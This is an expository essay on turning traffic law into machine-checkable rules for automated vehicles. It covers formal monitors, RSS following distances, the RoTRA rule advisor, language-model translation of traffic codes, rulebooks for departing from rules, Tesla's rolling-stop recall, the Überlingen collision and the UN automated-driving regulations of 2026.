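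The monitor's code could contain mistakes. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, addressed this with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first wrote the rules with terms such as "safe distance" left undefined. They then replaced each of these terms with a concrete definition, verified the replacements in Isabelle, and used it to generate the monitor's code. This gives good grounds for trusting that the monitor matches the formula, but lawyers still have to judge whether the formula matches the law.

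Formalising the traffic codes has been slow. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), the work on German overtaking law covered three rules. Earlier attempts, including one by Rizaldi and Althoff, started from the Vienna Convention. Maierhofer and colleagues found the Convention harder to formalise than national law because it is less concrete.

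### How human drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their motorway monitor on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from a drone dataset of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
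| Do not hold up traffic | 99.79% |
| All rules together | 36.56% |

The scores were 100% for three further rules, on stopping, on U-turns and reversing, and on leaving a lane for emergency vehicles. These scores mean little because the relevant situations never arose.

The failure rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle broke two, for example by both speeding and following too closely.

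The distance rule was also lenient. It assumed that the following car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², while the leader brakes at 10.5 m/s². When both cars travel at a steady 30 m/s, the rule requires a gap of only 11 m, which a car covers in little more than a third of a second. The required gap is much larger when one car is catching up with another: a car at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs 42 m. Closing speeds like this may account for many of the failures. A realistic human reaction time would have produced more failures.

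A car that keeps the formal distance therefore behaves differently from over a third of the drivers around it. The written rule is at best a partial convention, in Lewis's sense, on these roads, so the case for conformance has to rest more on safety and legality than on what other drivers expect.

For junctions, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, gives each German traffic sign a priority number. For example, a road with a stop sign scores 1, an unsigned road 3, and a priority road 4 or 5. If two vehicles have equal numbers, the one on the right goes first.

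The vehicle that has to yield may enter only if it does not "endanger" the other, and the researchers had to define that word too. In their version, a vehicle endangers another if it:

- occupies the area where their paths cross less than 1 second before the other arrives;
- enters that area less than half a second after the other has left; or
- makes the other brake at 1 m/s² or more when the two are within 15 m.

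At two German junctions recorded by drone, almost all drivers gave way as the formulas require. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule. Most of the others rolled slowly across the line, and some stopped on it or just beyond it. The 90% figure overstates compliance among vehicles that faced a stop sign. The rule has the form "if a vehicle passes a stop sign, then it has stopped", so vehicles that never meet a stop sign count as complying, and most of the recorded vehicles never met one.

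The researchers had also required a halt of 3 seconds within 1 m of the line, although their summary of the sign's legal text mentions only stopping and giving way. These drivers seem to share a convention of giving way, but to treat the complete halt as optional. An automated car that waits the full 3 seconds would satisfy the formula but could surprise the driver behind.

The junction formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists and buses, and assume an unobstructed view. Maierhofer and colleagues think that without such rules, automated cars probably can't be certified for roads they share with human drivers. If so, the rules will also have to cover the most vulnerable road users.

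### The distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Intel company that develops driving systems, reached a similar formula through engineering. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a minimum standard for every self-driving car. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the aim of RSS as a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. The rules permit assertive but not aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

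The RSS following distance assumes that the rear car might be accelerating at the moment the front car starts to brake. With *a* for that acceleration and the other letters as before, it is

*d* = *v*·*t* + ½*a*·*t*² + (*v* + *a*·*t*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*).

In this example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

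1. During the response time, the rear car covers 15 m at its original speed and another 0.25 m by accelerating. It is now travelling at 31 m/s.
2. To stop from 31 m/s, it needs 31²/8, or about 120.1 m.
3. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56.3 m.
4. The required gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m.

At 30 m/s, the 79 m gap in the RSS example is 2.6 seconds, while the common two-second rule gives 60 m. The two-second gap is enough if the driver behind reacts within two seconds and brakes as hard as the driver in front. The RSS gap is longer, despite a much quicker assumed response, because it allows for the rear car braking only half as hard as the front car. If the rear car were also certain to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 19 m.

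The longer gap reduces the road's capacity. If each car is 5 m long, a lane at 30 m/s carries about 1,660 cars an hour with gaps of 60 m, but only about 1,280 with gaps of 79 m, or 23% fewer.

Other drivers are also more likely to cut into long gaps. Suppose a car moves into the middle of the 79 m gap at the same speed. The car behind now has 37 m, less than half of what it needs. The required distance falls quickly as the car slows. If it brakes at about 1.5 m/s² for 3 seconds, the time allowed in the German formula, it will be travelling at about 25 m/s, and both the actual gap and the required one will be about 44 m. This braking is gentle, but everyone behind has to slow down too, and the car will have to brake again if someone else cuts in. If every car in a lane kept exactly 79 m, nobody could merge without breaking the rule, because a merging car would need a space of 163 m.

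A developer can prove a lot about such a rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof that cars obeying RSS do not collide longitudinally (along the lane). The proof depends on its assumptions, including a limit on how quickly the front car can slow down. A car that hits a fallen load, for example, can stop much faster than its brakes would allow.

RSS also has no basis in national law, as Maierhofer and colleagues point out in their junction study. Its formula is nearly the same as the one they derived from the StVO for motorways, yet at 30 m/s the RSS example above requires 79 m and theirs requires 11 m. Almost all of the difference comes from the braking and reaction values, so a regulator who approved the formula without those values would leave the required distance largely undecided.

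### "Must" and "should" in the Highway Code

In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Collenette, Dennis and Fisher covered far more of a traffic code by using simpler logic. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They split some rules and left out others that make no sense for an automated car, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility.

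The result is the Rules of the Road Advisor, or RoTRA. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs about the road, its intentions, and whether the situation is an emergency. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions appear in this input and returns the actions those rules call for, each labelled "must" or "should". For instance, when visibility is seriously reduced, using headlights is a "must" and using fog lights is a "should". The labels follow the Highway Code, where only a "must" has legal backing.

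RoTRA only gives advice, and the car's software decides what to do. An outside body can compare the advice with the car's behaviour without seeing the manufacturer's source code, which is useful for certification. But the comparison relies on the car reporting its situation accurately. Collenette and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. Even without deliberate deception, a car that mistakes a red light for a green one would receive the wrong advice and follow it.

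To see how much the "shoulds" matter, Collenette and colleagues put two simulated cars through three simple scenarios: a traffic light, an overtaking manoeuvre and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One car followed all the advice. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "musts" and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. Both stopped at red lights, but the second stayed in the overtaking lane after passing and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers judged that it was driving legally, strictly speaking, but would fail a driving test.

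The scenarios were basic and the researchers assessed the results themselves, but the result is plausible. Other drivers expect a car to move back after overtaking, whether or not the law requires it. An assessor who checked only the legally binding rules would miss much of the convention. Even the complete code has gaps, because it permits driving without headlights at night on a lit street, which would alarm other road users.

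Some of the "musts" are hard to check. When a simulated car reported that it had left a foggy area with its fog lights still on, RoTRA returned four legal duties: switch off the fog lights, be considerate to others, drive with care and attention, and do not drive dangerously. A monitor can check the first. Collenette and colleagues left others to define "considerate", and suggested that following the more specific "shoulds" might partly stand in for being considerate.

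### Translation by language model

Experts have written most of these formulas by hand, which is slow and must be repeated whenever the law changes. Researchers have recently tried using large language models to write them.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. When the prompt led the model through the roles in the rule, the scene on the road and then the logic, it translated 15 rules correctly. When the prompt gave worked examples instead of these steps, it translated 12 correctly from ordinary language and 11 from a simplified form of English. With only 20 rules, a difference of three or four is weak evidence that the step-by-step prompt is better.

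None of the methods tested could translate the rule against starting to overtake when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, because the version of Prolog they used has no built-in way to express time. Where a rule required a safe distance, the model often produced a term called "safe distance" with no number attached, which is faithful to the law but can't be used by a monitor.

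Human experts graded Zin and colleagues' translations, but doing this for an entire traffic code would be impractical. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried an automatic check on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver then tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent.

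On the first attempt, 44.7% of the rules translated by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed, compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then had a model find the step that had gone wrong and redo it. The best combination, in which GPT-5.2 translated and Claude located the errors, had a pass rate of 90.7%.

A rule can pass this check and still be wrong, for example if the first translation drops a condition that the later ones cannot recover. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English reconstructions. It flagged 12.5% of the rules that had passed in the best combination, so about 79% of the 150 rules passed both checks. This second model was itself unreliable on legal text. The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depended on something else. The researchers warn against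 using such translations in safety cases unless a qualified expert has reviewed them.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a different part of the problem, how to work out what the law requires in a particular traffic scene. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, and scored its answers by how much their wording overlapped with that of human experts, where 1 is a perfect match. Without help, the model scored 0.23 for things a driver must do and 0.15 for things a driver must not do. The scores rose to 0.73 and 0.77 when the researchers linked each legal provision to a structured list of road features. The unaided model could recall the law well for textbook-style questions from the driving licence exam, but couldn't apply it to real scenes. Fisher and colleagues had given this gap between recall and application as a reason not to rely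 on written exams for software.

Jian and colleagues also built a monitor from the derived requirements and ran it on 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The organisers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not represent everyday driving. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings, and the results suggest that a checker built with a language model can already find real faults.

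More capable models have appeared since these tests, and error rates will probably keep falling. In the meantime, it is safer not to use a language model for the final check. In *SanDRA*, a language model proposes driving actions and a separate program tests them against formulas that experts wrote, including the German safe-distance rule.

### Who decides what "reasonable" means

Where a traffic law gives no number, a better translation into machine-checkable rules can't supply one. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, explain the difficulty by contrasting rules for manufacturers with rules for drivers. Rules for manufacturers, such as those on brake design, are detailed and fairly easy to formalise, but rules for drivers use terms like "reasonable care and attention" because they have to cover unforeseen circumstances and balance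 competing values. The manufacturer of an automated car has to deal with both kinds of rule, because it also designs the system that does the driving.

At present, developers and researchers choose many of the numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues consulted court decisions, legal commentaries and lawyers, but still list their thresholds as "user-defined". Under German law, for example, a driver may pass a queue to their left at only slightly higher speed. The team set "slightly" at 20 km/h and defined congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane moving at 10 km/h or less. These choices are sensible, but another team could choose differently, and a car could then pass one team's monitor and fail the other's.

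A manufacturer also has an interest in the answer, because shorter gaps and bolder merging make the ride quicker while other road users bear part of the risk.

Courts have the authority to interpret the law, but they usually do so after something has gone wrong. English courts have long judged negligence by what a "prudent and reasonable man" would do, a phrase from an 1856 case. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) note in *Mind the Gaps* that negligence implies a state of mind, such as inattention, that only a human can have. Claims about faulty technology usually depend on whether the product was defective. Sartor and his colleagues argue that these two standards should converge, so that an automated car owes at least the care expected of a human driver in the same conditions. A court could apply that standard, but it doesn't specify in advance how many metres of space an engineer should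 make the car leave.

Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence of what happened. Automated cars record their surroundings, which weakens this reason. But the rules must still cover situations nobody foresaw, which is a better reason to keep some terms vague.

Regulators are in the best position to set the numbers that matter most. The choice between 60 m and 79 m trades crash risk against road capacity, and that is a public decision. A regulator can make it openly, before anyone is hurt, and apply it to every manufacturer. Courts would still decide whether a car that kept the official distance had driven carelessly, for instance on ice. Aviation works similarly: equipment standards define "well clear" as specific distances, while the regulation uses the phrase without numbers.

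Legislators need to settle some questions about how traffic law applies to driverless cars. McLachlan and colleagues ask who should make sure that children wear seat belts when a car has no driver. The law could require the car to check the belts and not move until they are fastened, or it could pass the duty to an adult passenger. Another example is the Highway Code's rule on using mirrors, which exists because people can't see behind themselves. A car with sensors all round may not need that rule.

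### The case for an official machine-readable code

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a machine-readable version of each country's traffic rules. If governments published these formal rules themselves, manufacturers and assessors would at least work from the same text. Software could also check the rules for conflicts before a car encounters them on the road.

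An official code would make it easier to sell the same car in many countries, because the manufacturer could swap one country's rules for another's without redesigning the rest of the software. When a law changed, every car could also switch to the new rule on the day it took effect, because manufacturers would not each have to interpret it first.

Sartor and colleagues go further and argue for a single code for human and automated drivers, as a matter of fairness. To test the idea, they wrote the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and a computer can run. Vague wording was again a problem. A driver's duty to stop behind the line at a stop sign is easy to formalise, but the duty to then wait for a "safe gap" is hard. Expressions such as "take extra care" would need additional rules to stand in for common sense.

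The most obvious objection is that translating the law takes a lot of work. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each Texas rule separately, but laws can refer to one another heavily, so a faithful translation would probably have to handle connected rules together. Vague terms are a harder problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Australian commentators' view that only prescriptive rules are easy to translate into code, and that a human needs to decide when a provision calls for judgement.

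Exact numbers can also encourage drivers, or the people who program cars, to aim for the minimum. A car travelling at 30 m/s and always following at 11.2 m would pass the German monitor, but few passengers would consider that careful driving. If police had enforced the same formulas against people, nearly two-thirds of the recorded motorway drivers would have been in breach within a few seconds.

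How much of traffic law has to be written as code depends on the code's legal status. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes a unified method, in which the code has to restate the full meaning of the legal text, from a paired method, in which the text keeps its ordinary legal interpretation. The unified method requires someone to define "considerate" completely. Under the paired method, a government could publish formulas for speed limits, stop lines, lane markings and following distances, and leave the other duties in words. Assessors would judge those duties by comparing the car with a careful human driver.

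The paired method is the more realistic of the two, but it would not give manufacturers complete certainty, because a court could still find that a car had broken the law even though it satisfied every published formula. To limit unexpected rulings, the government would have to publish the reasoning behind each number, including the assumed reaction time and braking, so that engineers and judges could tell when those assumptions no longer held.

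## Deciding when to depart from a rule

Even with a complete machine-readable traffic code, an automated car would sometimes have to break a rule. Human drivers do so in three situations:

- **Two rules conflict.** Outside business and residential districts, Nevada requires drivers to signal for at least 300 feet before a turn, but it lets them travel no more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. If entering the lane and making the turn each need their own signal, nobody can obey both rules.
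- **Common practice differs from the written rule.** More than a third of the recorded German motorway drivers kept less than the formal safe distance.
- **An emergency justifies a breach.** A driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a child.

A human driver decides on the spot whether to depart from a rule and, if necessary, explains the decision later to a police officer or a court, whereas a manufacturer has to decide in advance for every car that runs the software.

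### A truck beside a solid line

Suppose a delivery truck is double-parked in front of an automated car on a street where the law forbids crossing the solid centre line. The car can wait, cross the line, or squeeze past inside its lane.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled choices about when to depart from a rule. Each rule gives a course of action a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority.

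In this illustration, the truck leaves 2.3 m of the lane free, and the car is 1.9 m wide and should keep 1 m from any obstacle.

| Rule | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not stay blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1 m clear | 0 | 0.6 m short | 0 |
| Stay inside the line | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m over |

The planning software starts with the highest-ranked rule and discards every option that scores worse than the best one. It then applies the next rule to whatever is left. Avoiding collisions comes first but does not separate the options here, so the order of the other three rules decides:

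- With blockage first, then clearance, then the line, the car crosses the line.
- With blockage first, then the line, then clearance, it squeezes past.
- With clearance first, then the line, then blockage, it waits.

Censi and colleagues tried the first two orders with the planner for nuTonomy's research car. The planner crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping and stayed in the lane when the order was reversed. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a later planner with a ranking closer to the third. When a stationary vehicle blocked the lane and the car was moving slowly enough to stop, this planner broke its minimum-speed rule and stopped rather than change lanes.

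A strict ranking can give poor results because the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose the car uses the first order and an oncoming car will pass in ten seconds. Crossing now would cause a collision and waiting counts as blockage, so the car squeezes past with 40 cm to spare. A sensible driver would wait and then cross. The designer can get this result by not counting waits under 30 seconds as blockage. Censi and colleagues also allow rules of equal rank to share a weighted score. Someone still has to choose the time limit or the weights.

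The scores also affect what a car does once it has broken a rule. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score however far over it goes. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent over the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed.

### Who should set the ranking

nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A regulator would not have to rank all of them. If it left clearance and the solid line unranked, for example, manufacturers could choose either squeezing past or crossing, and an assessor would pass both. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and leave the rest to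 manufacturers.

One experiment supports this view. The planner received fabricated data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When the ranking treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When the ranking gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

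There is a moral case for the second ranking, since the people in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But it also protects the manufacturer from liability while allowing a harder crash, which is a good reason not to let manufacturers make the choice alone.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public questions of this kind during their review of automated vehicle law, and published the responses in 2019.

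| Should an automated vehicle ever do this? | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 56% in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 52% in favour |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 37% in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances | 123 | Evenly split |
| Edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injury | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

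Most supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement thought the vehicles should have the same options as human drivers. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, replied that swerving is very rarely the best response on a 30 mph street, and that the car's sensors might miss people coming out of buildings or gardens. In *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart would allow mounting the pavement only if a full safety case justified it.

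The question about speed concerned the margin in British police guidance, which is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph, making the threshold 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. In a poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% would let an automated car exceed the limit for safety and 68% to maintain traffic flow. Transport Canada noted that differences in speed between vehicles can contribute to crashes, so a car that keeps to the limit among faster traffic may add to the risk.

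The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety objected that the margin reflects the limited accuracy of enforcement equipment and the police's focus on serious offences, and does not give drivers permission to speed. Transport Systems Catapult expected manufacturers to compete until the top of the margin became the new limit. This would reduce safety significantly, since a car at 35 mph carries 36% more kinetic energy than one at 30 mph.

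Many respondents found the idea of a car edging through pedestrians shocking. Its strongest defender was Charles Fox of the University of Lincoln, who uses game theory to study encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles. He argued that if people learn that a car always yields, they will take priority every time and the car will never move. He concluded that the car must pose a small but credible threat. His argument requires blocking the car to have some unpleasant consequence for pedestrians, but it need not be an injury. Other respondents suggested loud warnings or even spraying water.

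The arguments are more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to public opinion because the respondents chose to take part and many were companies, law firms and campaign groups. Many respondents wanted the government to set ethical policies for these vehicles, partly because they feared that manufacturers would sell aggressive driving as a brand feature. An association of car dealers preferred to leave the matter to competition, but buyers' choices don't protect pedestrians.

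The Law Commissions concluded that no code could give a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum modelled on Singapore's working group, in which developers and regulators meet under an independent chair. Singapore's guidance puts safety first and traffic flow second, and one of its examples is crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

### Whether the rules define good driving

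Traffic law seldom ranks its rules, so an authority can't avoid these choices by defining good driving as following the rules of the road. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit order in the UK Highway Code, though, in which directions from a police officer override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. A driver can use this order to decide what to obey at roadworks, but it doesn't help with the truck.

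Vague terms are another obstacle. A driver entering a highway in Nevada must yield until she can proceed "with reasonable safety", but a car with better sensors can safely enter a gap that another car should not.

An experiment published in 2022 tested how far the text of the law determines what a car should do. Motional, the successor to nuTonomy, and Kontrol, which makes compliance-checking software, independently translated two Nevada rules into formal ones. Motional's team looked for the purpose of each rule and wrote broader, stricter versions, while Kontrol's team kept to the text. For example, the turn-signal rule sets a minimum signalling distance but no maximum. Kontrol's team set no maximum either, while Motional's team added one from other sources.

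The rule on yielding left even more open to interpretation. Under a strict reading, the yielding car must stay out of the whole junction until the other car has left, while under a lenient one it must stay out only of the area where their paths cross. The experiment was small, with two teams and two rules, but even the turn-signal rule, which looked more precise, produced different results.

The rules of the road therefore only partly define good driving. They are still the best place to start, because they are public and legislators answer to voters for them. An authority needs to add an order of priority and a safety standard.

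### Tesla's rolling stops

Many drivers treat a stop sign as an instruction to slow down and look. Tesla copied this habit in October 2020, when it released a "rolling stop" feature to some users of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the conditions. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if:

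- the driver had enabled the feature;
- the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

These conditions are stricter than those many human drivers apply. At 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 m. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues". But the feature depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. If it missed a cyclist, it would roll through when it most needed to stop. A full stop would have given the sensors and the human supervisor more time.

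The feature was also illegal in most states, according to Motor Authority. NHTSA officials met Tesla twice in January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 affected cars and disable the feature with a software update. The recall report cites a possible increase in collision risk as the reason and doesn't mention state traffic law.

The problem persisted, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same system. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could fail to stop completely, drive straight from a turn-only lane, and exceed speed limits.

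### The law or common practice

A car can conform to the law or to common practice, and a rolling stop conforms only to common practice. The argument for following common practice is that it makes the car more predictable, since a car that obeys a widely ignored rule may surprise the driver behind it.

One argument for following the law is that a manufacturer's decision to break it applies to many cars. A driver who rolls through a stop sign makes that choice for one car and risks a fine, but Tesla made it for thousands. Common practice also includes bad habits, which software could make permanent by copying them, and it often favours drivers over pedestrians, whom the written rules tend to treat better. Assessors would also find conformance to common practice harder to check, because the law is published but they would have to observe practice street by street.

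When drivers' usual practice differs from the law, the better choice depends on which is more cautious. Drivers move back after overtaking and use headlights on lit streets even where the law doesn't require it, and an automated car can do the same without breaking any rule. Where practice is less cautious, the car should follow the law. It can reduce the surprise to drivers behind by braking early and gently before a stop sign. If obeying a rule causes crashes, the authority should change the rule for everyone rather than leave each manufacturer to decide when to ignore it.

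### Emergency authority in the air

Section 91.3 of the US flight rules allows a pilot in command to deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as an in-flight emergency requires. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has a similar provision for right-of-way, quoted in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. Under this provision, an aircraft with priority must hold its heading and speed, but its pilot is still responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

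This leaves pilots free to act but doesn't specify how two pilots should choose compatible actions. In the accident the BFU was investigating, two crews chose incompatible ones.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two. Their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 ft and under the same controller in Zurich.

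The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice the management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines, and the backup telephone system was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller, busy with a delayed Airbus, noticed it with 43 seconds left.

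Both aircraft carried TCAS, and the two units coordinated so that one commanded a climb and the other a descent.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller orders a descent |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a descent; crew obeys | Crew starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the order |
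| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports the descent; controller does not hear | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS commands a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight had pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then added to the confusion by reporting the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

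The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but its description of the system gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU listed the crew's descent against the TCAS command and the controller's late instruction as the two immediate causes of the accident. It also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS.

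Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on it. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 ft by the time they met. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 ft below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the gap would have been larger.

The right-of-way rule was another solution. The Tupolev was on the Boeing's right, so the Boeing had to give way and the Tupolev had to hold its course. A Russian national rule, which did not apply over Germany, would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS commands. As with Lewis's dropped telephone call, several solutions would have worked only if both sides used the same one.

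### The order of priority after Überlingen

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands, whatever a controller said before, during or after them, unless doing so was too dangerous. Japan had made the same request after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in January 2001, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation company's account of the Überlingen accident. A trainee controller had contradicted TCAS in the Japanese case too. US rules already gave TCAS priority, as the aviation writer James Albright notes. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, and a TCAS command now takes precedence over a controller's instruction everywhere.

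The new order of priority makes sense because the two TCAS units coordinate with each other, while the controller may not know what they have commanded. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, and the controller missed the message. The drawback is that pilots may have to depart from both the controller's instructions and the right-of-way rules, as FlightGlobal reported from the BFU's findings.

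Regulators can let automated cars rank traffic rules differently when stuck behind a parked truck, as long as each ranking is safe. Two automated cars that meet on a narrow street need the same ranking; otherwise both may advance or both may wait. Human drivers settle such encounters with a wave or a flash of the headlights, but two automated vehicles cannot rely on those signals. The Law Commissions suggested adding rules to the Highway Code for conflicts between them.

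## Testing an automated vehicle against a careful human driver

A car could obey every written rule on priority, speed limits and following distance and still pass a school too fast as the children come out. When a human driver does this, police and courts ask what a careful and competent driver would have done. Regulators now ask the same question about automated vehicles, both before approval and after a crash.

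The comparison with a careful human driver covers situations that the writers of the rules did not foresee, and most people already understand it. A court applies it to one driver on one occasion, knowing how the occasion ended. It is harder for a regulator to apply in advance to a machine that will meet millions of situations, many of which nobody has described.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts with the same technical basis, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both apply to any system that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. They cover both cars that may ask a user to take over and cars with no steering wheel.

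Under both texts, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The more specific driving requirements contain few numbers. According to the draft language Sidley quotes, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the car "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The car must also comply with traffic law. The manufacturer has to choose its own figures for how large a gap the car should leave or how fast it should react, and defend them in the safety case.

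Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car responds to other vehicles cutting in as well as a careful driver would. The rules call for three kinds of test, and each makes up for a weakness in the others:

- **Simulation** can cover thousands of variations, including some too dangerous to stage, but the results depend on how well the software imitates real sensors, tyres and drivers. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulation tools are credible.
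- **Track tests** use the real car in a few chosen situations. They can confirm that it brakes as the simulation predicted.
- **Road tests** expose the car to events that nobody planned. They show which kinds of cut-in actually happen, although dangerous ones are rare.

The authority reviews the safety case and can run its own tests. Proposed guidance for the new rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow an assessor to choose scenarios within the car's design conditions, at their edge or beyond them.

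The authority also examines the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find hazards, deal with them and check that its remedies work, from the first design until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors must review the system periodically. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a summary of the rules by lawyers, adds that these duties also apply to suppliers and software developers.

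After approval, the car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety figures every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the design conditions. Another proposal for the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add repeated departures from the driving requirements to this list. The authority would then learn of a car that kept breaking a traffic rule, even if it had never hit anything.

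Sandhu and colleagues also report that the rules assume the software will not change its driving by learning inside the vehicle. If it did, a car that passed a behavioural test in March might drive differently in June. The manufacturer can still change how the car drives through software updates, which the rules require it to manage.

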